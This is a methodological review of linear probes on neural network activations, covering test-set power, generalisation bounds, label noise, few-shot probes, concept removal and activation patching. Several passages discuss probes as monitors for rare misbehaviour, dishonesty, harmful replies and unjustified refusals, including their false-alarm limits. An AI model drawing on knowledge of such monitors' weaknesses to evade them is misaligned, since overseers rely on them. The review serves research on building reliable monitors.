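An experimenter who tries many layers and reports only the best test score should compare it with the highest score any layer reaches with shuffled labels, not with the chance level of 0.5. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes predict whether answers to medical questions are correct. Their AUROC was 0.710 to 0.770 with real labels and averaged 0.488 over all layers with shuffled labels. But at the best layer for each model and writing style, the probes with shuffled labels reached 0.497 to 0.622.

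### Sampling error on the test set

If a probe's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on m independent test items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). For a measured accuracy of 90% on 200 items, this is about 2.1 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 86% or as high as 94%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

When two probes classify the same items, only those that exactly one of them gets right help to tell which is better. McNemar's test uses this. Let b be the number of items that only probe A gets right, and c the number that only probe B gets right:

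χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A χ² value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose A scores 90% and B scores 88% on 1,000 items. If b is 60 and c is 40, χ² is 4.0 and the difference is just significant. If b is 110 and c is 90, the accuracies are unchanged but χ² is only 2.0.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 0.8. For McNemar's test at the 5% level, this takes roughly

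m ≈ 7.85 q / Δ²

test items, where Δ is the difference in accuracy and q is the share of items that exactly one probe gets right. A difference of 2 points needs about 2,000 items if q is 10% and about 3,900 if q is 20%.

These formulas assume that items are independent, but words from the same sentence or prompts from the same template are not. *Before the Choice* (2026) looks for information about continuations that a language model does not choose. Its main probe trains on 2,625 examples from only 226 families. For a claim about new families, the effective sample size may be much closer to 226.

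The formulas also don't account for chance differences between training samples. To address this, Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, fit a "mass-mean" probe 100 times, each time to a different sample of 1,600 sentences, and score it on other sentences. The probe's weights are the difference between the average vectors of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Li and Kim then do the same with shuffled labels.

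Li and Kim count a probe as successful only if it beats the shuffled version by at least 5 points on average and the difference is significant after correcting for multiple tests. They chose the 5-point threshold after looking at a control position just before the word that makes a sentence ungrammatical, where the differences ranged from −2.6 to 1.7 points.

The 5-point margin probably protects against false positives better than the significance test does. Most of the English datasets have 2,000 sentences, so two random samples of 1,600 share about 1,280 sentences. The 100 runs are therefore far from independent, and a test that treats them as independent can make tiny differences look significant.

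### Planning a dataset from a pilot study

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, propose a way to choose the size of a dataset before collecting all of it:

1. Choose two set-ups that differ only in the representation or only in the probe, and label a small pilot dataset.
2. Train both probes and measure the difference in accuracy.
3. If the difference is very small, say half a point, repeat the pilot on other samples. If the two still look the same, treat the comparison as "collapsed" and stop, because more data won't help.
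4. Otherwise, put half the difference into a generalisation bound and solve for the number of training examples.
5. Add validation and test sets. With their ratio of 4:1:1, the total is 1.5 times the training set.

A generalisation bound limits how far a probe fitted on n examples can be from the best probe of its kind. Theirs holds with probability 1 − δ and, for accuracy, equals

√(2 ln(2F/δ) / n)

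where F is the number of different probes that the computer can represent.

Zhu and colleagues give a worked example with vectors of D = 4,096 numbers, n = 65,536 and δ = 10⁻⁸. A two-class linear probe has D + 1 32-bit weights, each of which can take 2³² values. They count 2³² × (D + 1) probes and get a bound of 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points of accuracy.

That count is wrong because the numbers of possible values for each weight must be multiplied together. Two weights with ten possible values each allow 100 combinations, not 20. The correct count is 2^(32(D + 1)), which gives a bound of about 1.7. Two accuracies cannot differ by more than 1, so this bound rules nothing out. Lowering it to 0.05 would take about 73 million training examples, not the 40,000 that Zhu and colleagues give.

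The same miscount affects the sizes they recommend. For BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, their rule requires about 384/Δ² training examples, or 23,000 to detect a difference of 13 points. The correct count gives about 8 million. Other standard bounds depend on the number of weights, not the bits used to store them, and are on the order of √((D + 1)/n). In the worked example this is 0.25 before constants, still too loose to separate probes a few points apart.

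The power simulations don't use the bound, so its failure doesn't affect them. Zhu and colleagues repeatedly sampled from the test data, ran McNemar's test on each sample, and estimated power as the share of significant results. They did this for five training runs of each probe. The table gives approximate figures for six comparisons. InferSent is a recurrent sentence encoder, and GloVe is a set of non-contextual word vectors, which they averaged over each sentence.

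| Comparison | Task | Difference (points) | Test items for a power of 0.8 | Training examples used with them | Training examples recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and a damaged BERT | Are two words swapped? | 9–15 | 256 | 1,024 | 17,000–50,000 |
| BERT and InferSent | Sentence length | 7–20 | 768 | 3,072 | 10,000–95,000 |
| BERT and InferSent | Are two clauses swapped? | 2–6 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 100,000–1.1 million |
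| Linear probe and MLP on BERT | Sentence length | 2.5–5 | 3,072 | 12,288 | 40,000–148,000 |
| BERT and GloVe | Tense | 1–5 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 158,000–4.6 million |
| Linear probe and MLP on BERT | Are two words swapped? | 1–2 | More than 16,384 | More than 65,536 | 0.8–7.8 million |

A few hundred test items were enough to distinguish BERT from a copy trained on scrambled text, but distinguishing it from GloVe took thousands. Zhu and colleagues treat the GloVe comparison as collapsed, although they could also have missed a real difference of about 1 point.

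Apart from that comparison, they report that their recommended sizes always gave a power above 0.8. This is weak evidence for the rule, because the recommendations were 3 to 280 times the sizes that had proved sufficient. The rule is also unstable, since it divides by the square of the pilot difference. For BERT and GloVe, a pilot with 256 test items led to a recommendation of 158,000 training examples, and a larger pilot led to 4.6 million because its difference happened to be under 1 point.

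It seems better to estimate the disagreement rate q and the accuracy difference Δ from the pilot and use the formula for McNemar's test. Even then, a very small pilot is of little use. If two probes disagree on 20% of items, the estimated difference in their accuracy has a standard error of 5.6 points with 64 test items.

In these experiments the training and test sets grew together. A larger test set makes the estimate of a difference more precise, but a larger training set may change the difference itself. High statistical power at one training size therefore doesn't show that the ranking holds at another.

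Zhu and colleagues also list the sizes of existing datasets. SentEval, a collection of sentence-level probing tasks, has 120,000 examples per task, more than most comparisons need. But the tasks from *oLMpics* have between 280 and 599 test items, and the Marathi treebank has 448 test words. If two probes disagree on a fifth of those words, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so BERT's narrow loss to fastText on Marathi parsing could easily be due to chance.

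### Rankings at different training sizes

Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much training size affects the ranking of sentence encoders. They compared seven encoders on nine English tasks, using four kinds of classifier and six training sizes from 2,000 to 100,000 examples. For each pair of sizes, they calculated the rank correlation between the encoders' scores.

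For logistic regression (the linear probe), MLPs and random forests, the correlation between training sizes averaged about 0.8, and the lowest for any pair of sizes was about 0.5. For naive Bayes, a very simple classifier, the average was 0.63 and the minimum 0.17. An experimenter using an ordinary probe can therefore expect the ranking to stay broadly similar when the training size changes, but not to match in detail.

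Eger and colleagues found the rankings most stable at 10,000 and 20,000 examples and least stable at 2,000 and 100,000. They recommend logistic regression with about 10,000 examples, but concede that their region of stability is not a "region of truth". They measure stability at each size by how well its ranking agrees, on average, with the rankings at the other sizes. If rankings change gradually as data grows, the smallest and largest sizes will agree least with the rest, even if 100,000 examples give the most accurate ranking.

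They also tried different class balances, but balance seemed to matter less, so they did not vary it in the main experiment, to save computation. This is somewhat reassuring about moderate imbalance when ranking sentence encoders, but safety researchers now face far more extreme ratios, with thousands of ordinary examples for each dangerous one.

### Scarce data, uneven classes and wrong labels

A probe trained on too few examples can miss information that is present in the vectors it reads. *Before the Choice* includes a control that tests whether its method can find information of a known kind in vectors of 5,376 numbers. The control probe's score rose from 0.394 with about 218 training examples to 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. Someone who had stopped at 218 might have taken the low score as evidence that the vectors lacked the information.

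One proposed remedy is to give the probe better inputs by using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This network converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero. Ideally, each latent stands for one recognisable concept. A probe that needs only a few latents should be less likely to overfit than one that weighs thousands of raw activations.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 two-class datasets, mostly with activations from Gemma-2-9B. The tasks ranged from recognising spam to deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and MLPs, and made the data worse in three ways:

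- For scarcity, they used 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples.
- For imbalance, they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, in both the training and the test data.
- For label noise, they flipped up to half of the training labels and kept the test labels as they were.

For the first two, they imitated a practitioner who picks the method with the best validation score and then measures it on the test set, once with only the ordinary methods available and once with the SAE probes added. For label noise, where the validation labels would be wrong too, they compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe.

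The SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any training size, class ratio or noise level. They did better on some datasets, but a practitioner could not reliably tell in advance which ones. These averages, taken over 113 datasets, are fairly strong evidence against a general benefit, at least for the SAEs of that time and for probes that read only the last token.

With very few examples, Kantamneni and colleagues could hardly choose between methods, because most had perfect validation scores. With 4 to 12 examples, they held out two at a time, and with 2 or 3 they had to validate on the training data. They broke ties in favour of SAE probes, so the fact that SAE probes were often selected at small sizes is not evidence that they performed better. An experimenter with ten labelled examples has to choose a probe largely from experience with other datasets. In ordinary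 conditions, logistic regression was most often the best method.

Real datasets also contain wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. Some of these contradictions may be the models' mistakes, since native speakers had disagreed with only 13% of the labels in an earlier check. In another dataset, texts by ChatGPT tended to end in a full stop, while texts by people tended to end in a space. Collecting more examples in the same way would only help a probe learn that shortcut.

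### One to ten positive examples

A developer who wants to detect a rare kind of misbehaviour may have thousands of harmless examples and only a few harmful ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) test whether the extra harmless examples help. They compare training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples with training on all the harmless examples and giving each harmful one more weight in the training loss.

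They tried both on spam emails, using activations from Gemma-2-9B and 1,750 negatives, and on MASK, an honesty test, using Llama-3.3-70B and 340 negatives. They measured AUROC and recall, averaged over ten random splits. Recall here is the share of positives that a probe catches when it raises false alarms on 1% of negatives. The table shows how much the extra negatives changed each measure, averaged over five probes. The SMS row gives the results for the email probes on text messages.

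| Test data | 1–10 positives: AUROC | 1–10 positives: recall | 50–150 positives: AUROC | 50–150 positives: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty (MASK) | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam by SMS | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

A simple calculation suggests why the gain in AUROC disappears. If both classes vary equally, the variance of a mass-mean probe's weights is proportional to 1/n₊ + 1/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With five of each, the sum is 0.40. Raising the negatives to 1,750 lowers it to 0.20, the same as having ten of each. With 100 of each, the sum is only 0.02, so halving it makes little difference. By this calculation, adding negatives to a balanced dataset helps at most as much as doubling the dataset.

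Even this is useful, because the negatives take almost no effort to collect, but the evidence is limited. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, as Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge. They also removed the examples that the model seemed to get wrong, which probably made detection easier. Recall fell on text messages, so the probes may have learned from the extra negatives what is normal in that company's emails rather than what is normal in general.

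The averages cover only the five probes with the highest AUROC in the range from 1 to 10 positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept the settings fixed for their main results and used no validation set, which is realistic, but they chose which probes to average using scores that a practitioner with only three positive examples would not have.

They also asked GPT-4o-mini to write more spam from 1 to 10 real examples. For the five best probes, doubling the positives with generated emails raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Performance fell at ten or twenty times the original number, perhaps because the probes learned the style of the generated emails. A developer could not easily check whether generated examples were realistic for misbehaviour that nobody understands well.

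In the Qwen3 family, probes on larger models tended to need fewer positive examples, especially in the range from 1 to 10. There were exceptions, such as on text messages, where probes on the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes beat those on the 4-billion-parameter model. These results come from spam detection experiments that probed one layer per model, so the larger models' advantage could partly reflect the choice of layers.

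Tyagi and Heimersheim tested on equal numbers of positives and negatives, which makes the scores comparable but can mislead anyone planning to use such a probe. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a probe that detects half of the harmful ones with a false-alarm rate of 1% would find 50 harmful conversations in a million and raise almost 10,000 false alarms. Measuring a much lower false-alarm rate takes many negative test examples. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a test set with 1,000 negatives would most likely produce no false alarms.

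### Covering every kind of example

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) measured learning curves for three properties that a developer might want to monitor: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could injure someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and the test conversations came from 14 datasets. Most results are for Gemma-3-27B.

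A learning curve is counted here as saturated once no further doubling of the data adds more than 0.01 to AUROC. When the prompts described the kinds of conversation in the test data, the high-stakes probes saturated at 110 to 170 examples. Three of the four curves for harmful replies saturated at 110 to 350 examples. No curve for instruction-following saturated below 350, and two of the four were still rising at 590.

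Checkervarty also fitted a curve to each set of results to estimate the half-gain size, the number of examples at which a probe has made half of its eventual improvement. The median was 22 for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, and 164 for instruction-following. A probe needs many more examples to make most of its improvement. With the simplest form of his curve, reaching 90% takes nine times the half-gain size, or about 200 examples for the first two tasks and 1,500 for instruction-following.

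A reply can fail to follow instructions by refusing without reason, drifting off topic or contradicting a document the user supplied. Instruction-following could need more data because each of these kinds of failure is harder to learn, or because they have little in common. To separate the two explanations, Checkervarty trained probes only on the kind of example they would be tested on. The median half-gain size was then about 11 for instruction-following and 7 for the other two properties, so individual kinds were about equally easy to learn across the three properties.

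The kinds differed in how well they substituted for one another. When he left out all examples of the tested kind, high-stakes probes still achieved 95% of the improvement that the full mixture gave, and instruction probes achieved about two thirds. Instruction probes needed about five times as many examples when trained on the full mixture as when trained on only the tested kind. The order was the same with real conversations. A developer can save labels by listing the kinds of case a monitor should catch, then training a probe on one kind and testing it on the others. If the probe transfers well, adding more kinds helps little. Otherwise, each kind needs its own examples.

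These curves leave out the labelled real conversations that Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training: 1,908 for high-stakes situations, 404 for instruction-following and 290 for harmful replies. A developer without them might need more synthetic examples to reach the same score.

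## Does the network use what a probe can extract?

A probing score can't show whether a network uses a property, so researchers have tested this by training networks on tasks that don't require the property, deleting the property from a representation, and copying activations from one input to another.

### Decoding a property that was useless in training

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data in which a grammatical property never varied, and so could not help with the task, and then probed for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They built three restricted training sets from MultiNLI, which has about 393,000 such sentence pairs. In the first set, the main verbs of both sentences were always in the past tense. In the second, all subjects were singular,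 and in the third, all direct objects were singular.

For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large random samples of MultiNLI, in which the property did vary. They then trained a small MLP to predict the property from each network's sentence vectors. The probe's training and test sentences used different verbs or nouns, so the probe could not succeed by memorising each word's tense or number. The table gives probe accuracy in per cent for a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence. Chance is 50%.

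| Property | GloVe vectors: varied in training | GloVe vectors: constant in training | Random vectors: varied | Random vectors: constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The probe does almost equally well whether or not the property could have been useful. Across the four types of network that started from GloVe vectors, the largest gap in accuracy was 2.6 points. Most of the information seems to come from GloVe, since accuracy falls sharply when the word vectors start out random. A researcher who probed only the finished network might have concluded that it learned about tense from the inference task.

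Even with random starting vectors, the probes stay above chance. Ravichander and colleagues studied this with an artificial task in which a network must determine whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe still detected whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance. The probe was less accurate on smaller networks, although these solved the task just as well. A network may therefore keep irrelevant information because it has spare capacity.

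The experiment shows that the probe's score would look the same if networks trained on ordinary data ignored tense, but not that they do ignore it. The restricted sets also probably included some pairs with different tenses, because the rules for detecting tense agreed with an existing set of labels only 89% of the time.

### Removing what a linear probe finds

If a network uses a property, deleting the property from its representation should change its output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a procedure:

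1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove from every representation h the directions that the probe uses. For a single direction w, this means replacing h with h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w, after which the weighted sum w·h′ is zero for every input.
3. Train a new probe on the altered representations and remove its directions too. Continue until a probe does at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.
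4. Pass the altered representations to the rest of the network and measure how its predictions change.
5. Repeat step 4 after removing the same number of random directions, since any deletion may do some damage.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT and measured how often BERT correctly identified the word at each position. The input included that word, and BERT was right 94% of the time before any removal. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

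| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words correct without the property | Words correct without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency arc labels | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
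| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can extract but the network does not seem to need. A linear probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing the information the probe uses does not hurt BERT's word prediction. This result applies only to what BERT does after its last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT and removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, word prediction suffered most when the removal was in the middle layers.

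The result for dependency labels is much less informative, because the procedure removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the network. They print a rank correlation of 8.5, which is impossible, but 0.085 would fit their p-value of 0.871. With only six properties, the correlation depends heavily on how one measures importance. If importance is the damage from removing a property minus the damage from removing random directions, its correlation with probe accuracy is 0.58. If one instead compares the total damage with how much more accurate the probe is than always guessing the most common label, the correlation is 0.77. None of these correlations is statistically significant. The experiment is therefore a good counterexample to the idea that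 a network must use any information a probe can extract, but it provides little evidence about how often networks do use such information.

The layer where a probe works best can also differ from the layer where the information matters most. When the word was hidden, probes identified the 12 parts of speech accurately only towards the end of the network, but removing the part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12.

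### Did the procedure remove the right thing?

Amnesic probing assumes that the probe's directions represent the property and nothing else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this assumption can fail even under ideal conditions, where the property has its own coordinates and these predict it perfectly. A probe may still give some weight to a correlated feature. If that feature also separates the training examples closest to the boundary, giving it some weight increases their distance from the boundary, and common training methods favour boundaries with larger margins.

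Suppose a representation has one coordinate for a person's profession and one for gender, and a classifier predicts the profession from the sign of the first, ignoring gender. Two people with the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same profession and different genders.

A perfect gender probe would have the direction (0, 1), and removing it would turn both vectors into (1, 0). But if profession and gender are correlated in the training data, the probe may learn the direction (0.6, 0.8). Removing this direction turns the vectors into (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). The classifier now assigns the two people different professions solely because their genders differ. An experimenter would see the classifier's predictions change and wrongly conclude that it had been using gender all along.

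Kumar and colleagues tested this with classifiers they had trained not to use a property, by keeping it constant in the training data. One classifier, based on RoBERTa, detected contradictions between sentences, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "never". Removing information about negation should not have affected its accuracy, but accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal. On two sets of tweets, where the properties were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

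Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. In an artificial dataset where sentence length was the irrelevant property, length matched the task label in 80% of examples. By the time accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger shift than before the removal.

Removing a property from a representation until a linear probe for it falls to chance can harm task performance even if the network doesn't use the property. Suppose the task label and the property agree on 80% of examples. If a linear classifier can solve the task from the representation, a linear probe can predict the property with 80% accuracy, so reducing the probe to chance must harm the task. Comparing with the removal of random directions doesn't solve this problem, because removing directions that matter for the task does more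 harm than removing random ones, whether or not the network uses the property.

The same objection applies to removing part-of-speech information from BERT. A word's tag can usually be predicted from the word alone, as the dictionary lookup's 86% accuracy showed, so removing all linear information about the tag probably also removes some information about which word it is. BERT could then fail to predict the word even if it never used the part of speech.

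Elazar and colleagues have a partial answer. They added the correct tag for each word to the altered representations and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered from 12.3% to 92.7% with 45 tags, and from 61.9% to 97.3% with 12. (The extra training and added labels raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even without removal.) The altered representations must still have distinguished between words with the same tag, so the removal was fairly selective. For dependency labels, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%. But because the output layer was retrained to use the tag, the recovery doesn't show that the original layer used it.

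Removal can also leave too much behind, because it deletes only what a linear probe can find. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, later layers made most of it available again. Probes on those layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The output may therefore change little even when a network uses a property, so the size of the change, large or small, is weak evidence of whether it does.

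Kumar and colleagues suggest testing any removal method on a classifier known not to use the property. The method should not change that classifier's predictions. Such a classifier is easy to train for a simple task but hard to obtain for a large language model.

### Replacing activations instead of deleting them

Activation patching does not require identifying a property's directions. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other at a chosen layer and position, and sees whether the output changes accordingly. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) used it to check what probes had suggested about how language models write rhymes.

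Ma and Rui gave models the first line of a couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and let them write a second line that should rhyme with it. If a model chooses a rhyme before it starts the second line, information about the final word should be present at the line break. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the word the model went on to write, and tested the probes on 200 others.

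In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, probes at the line break clearly outperformed probes at the first word of the new line. In Gemma-3, the largest gap between the two at any layer grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion one. The rhyming word was about eight tokens away, but on ordinary text, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies alone did.

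Ma and Rui found rhyme information at the line break in three models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it there. To test this, they took the activation at the line break from a couplet with a different rhyme and copied it into the original run. In Gemma, the second line then followed the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it almost never did, whichever layer they patched. Those two models changed their rhyme only when they replaced the activation at the last word of the first line.

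In the other two models, the line break may have picked up the information by attending to the preceding word, without later layers reading it from there. Replacing the last word's activation was effective at every layer, even though the line break still held information from the original rhyme, so it is unlikely that the line break had much influence. This also makes it less likely that the models use both positions, with the original word outweighing the patched line break.

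The positive result for Gemma comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each. The rate ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the average is 48% to 78%. Patching also replaces the entire activation vector, not just the part that the probe reads, so the result shows that something in the vector controls the rhyme, but not that the probe's directions do.

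Ma and Rui traced the route this information takes. They replaced the outputs of only five attention heads, the components that move information between positions, with the outputs those heads produced when the activation of the first line's last word came from the other couplet. This changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole vector. The information at the line break that affects the rhyme therefore seems to come largely from the first line's last word, through a few identifiable heads.

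### Information that prompted answers do not show

A probe may also recover information that is absent from a model's answers, as in the study of time series by Schumacher and colleagues. The clearest case is Llama with plots alone. The probe scored about 0.68, which the untrained baseline could not explain, while Llama's own answers reached an average F1 score of only 0.132.

Schumacher and colleagues conclude that prompting underestimates what the models can do. However, their probes learned from labelled examples, while the prompts contained none. A model may represent the shape of a muscle signal in detail without encoding which shape belongs to which class. The probe learns this connection from the labels. Testing whether the model could use its own representation would require giving it the same labelled examples, in the prompt or through fine-tuning.

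The gap also depends on the model and the task. On recordings of muscle activity, Mistral's answers based on plots scored 0.663 and its probe 0.796, while Llama's answers scored 0.159 and its probe 0.933. So the study supports using the models' activations as inputs to a classifier, but it doesn't show that the models compute the answer but don't output it. A poor answer to one question also doesn't show that a model never uses the information for anything else.

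### Extractability and what a fine-tuned model learns to use

A network that doesn't currently use an extractable property may come to rely on it after further training. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether codelength, the number of bits needed to send the labels, predicts which of two features a model will adopt.

In one task, Lovering and colleagues trained a model to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. "The guards of the bank watch the door" is grammatical because the verb agrees with "guards". At first, every grammatical sentence in the training data also had a singular noun just before the verb, here "bank", and no ungrammatical sentence did, so the model could learn either the agreement rule or this shortcut. They then added counterexamples such as "The guards of the bank watches the door", which is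 ungrammatical even though a singular noun comes just before the verb. They increased the share of counterexamples from 0 to 50% and recorded how many the model needed before it followed the agreement rule almost perfectly.

They repeated this for 20 pairs of rules and shortcuts. The easier the real rule was to extract compared with the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pre-trained language model. The ratio of the two codelengths usually predicted behaviour better than either alone. Models could learn the rule without counterexamples when it was at least as easy to extract as the shortcut.

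An experiment with a small recurrent network trained on sequences of ten numbers shows how large the effect can be. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the real rule was the presence of the number 1, both the rule and the shortcut took less than 0.4 kilobits to encode, and the network stopped using the shortcut once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted it. When the real rule was that the first and last numbers are equal, the rule took about 398 kilobits to encode, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

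These results are good evidence that extractability predicts what a model learns to use, but they don't come from probes in the strict sense. Lovering and colleagues computed the codelengths by training the whole model on each feature, without freezing any weights. They therefore compared how quickly a model learns each feature alone with which feature it relies on when it can learn both. A frozen probe might predict that reliance less well. They also note that they have not shown that the relationship is causal. One could test this by making a feature easier to extract through additional training and seeing whether the model then learns to use it more readily.

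*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies the same approach to GPT-2 trained by reinforcement learning and finds a similar preference. Across its ten pairs of features, the shortcut's codelength ranges from 0.19 to 5.64 times that of the intended feature.

Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, tested whether the accuracies of probes on frozen representations can predict how well a model will perform after fine-tuning. They probed 12 layers of each of 25 models for seven properties, such as tense and the depth of the syntax tree, which gave 84 accuracies per model. They used linear regression to predict the models' performance on six language tasks from these accuracies. With the three most predictive accuracies for each task, the prediction error was 42% to 81% lower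 than with random numbers as inputs.

This overstates how useful the probes are. For each task, Zhu and colleagues reported the best of the 95,284 possible combinations of three accuracies out of 84. With only 25 models, some combinations would predict performance fairly well by luck. The random baseline doesn't seem to have been selected in the same way.

The results without this selection are less impressive. When Zhu and colleagues used all 12 layers for a single property, they reduced the error by an average of 38% to 43%, depending on the property. But the baseline, a regression with 12 random inputs and about 20 training models, overfits badly. By a standard formula, always predicting the average performance would give an error about 42% lower than the baseline's. So on average, these probes may have done no better than using no probes at all, although they did much better on some tasks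 and worse on others.

The 25 models were also not independent, because they came from five original models, most of which Zhu and colleagues had damaged to different degrees by training them on scrambled text. Such training probably lowers both probe accuracy and performance after fine-tuning. Probe scores could then help a developer choosing between the models to identify the more damaged ones. But this would not show that a model relies on tense, or any other probed property, to perform the task.
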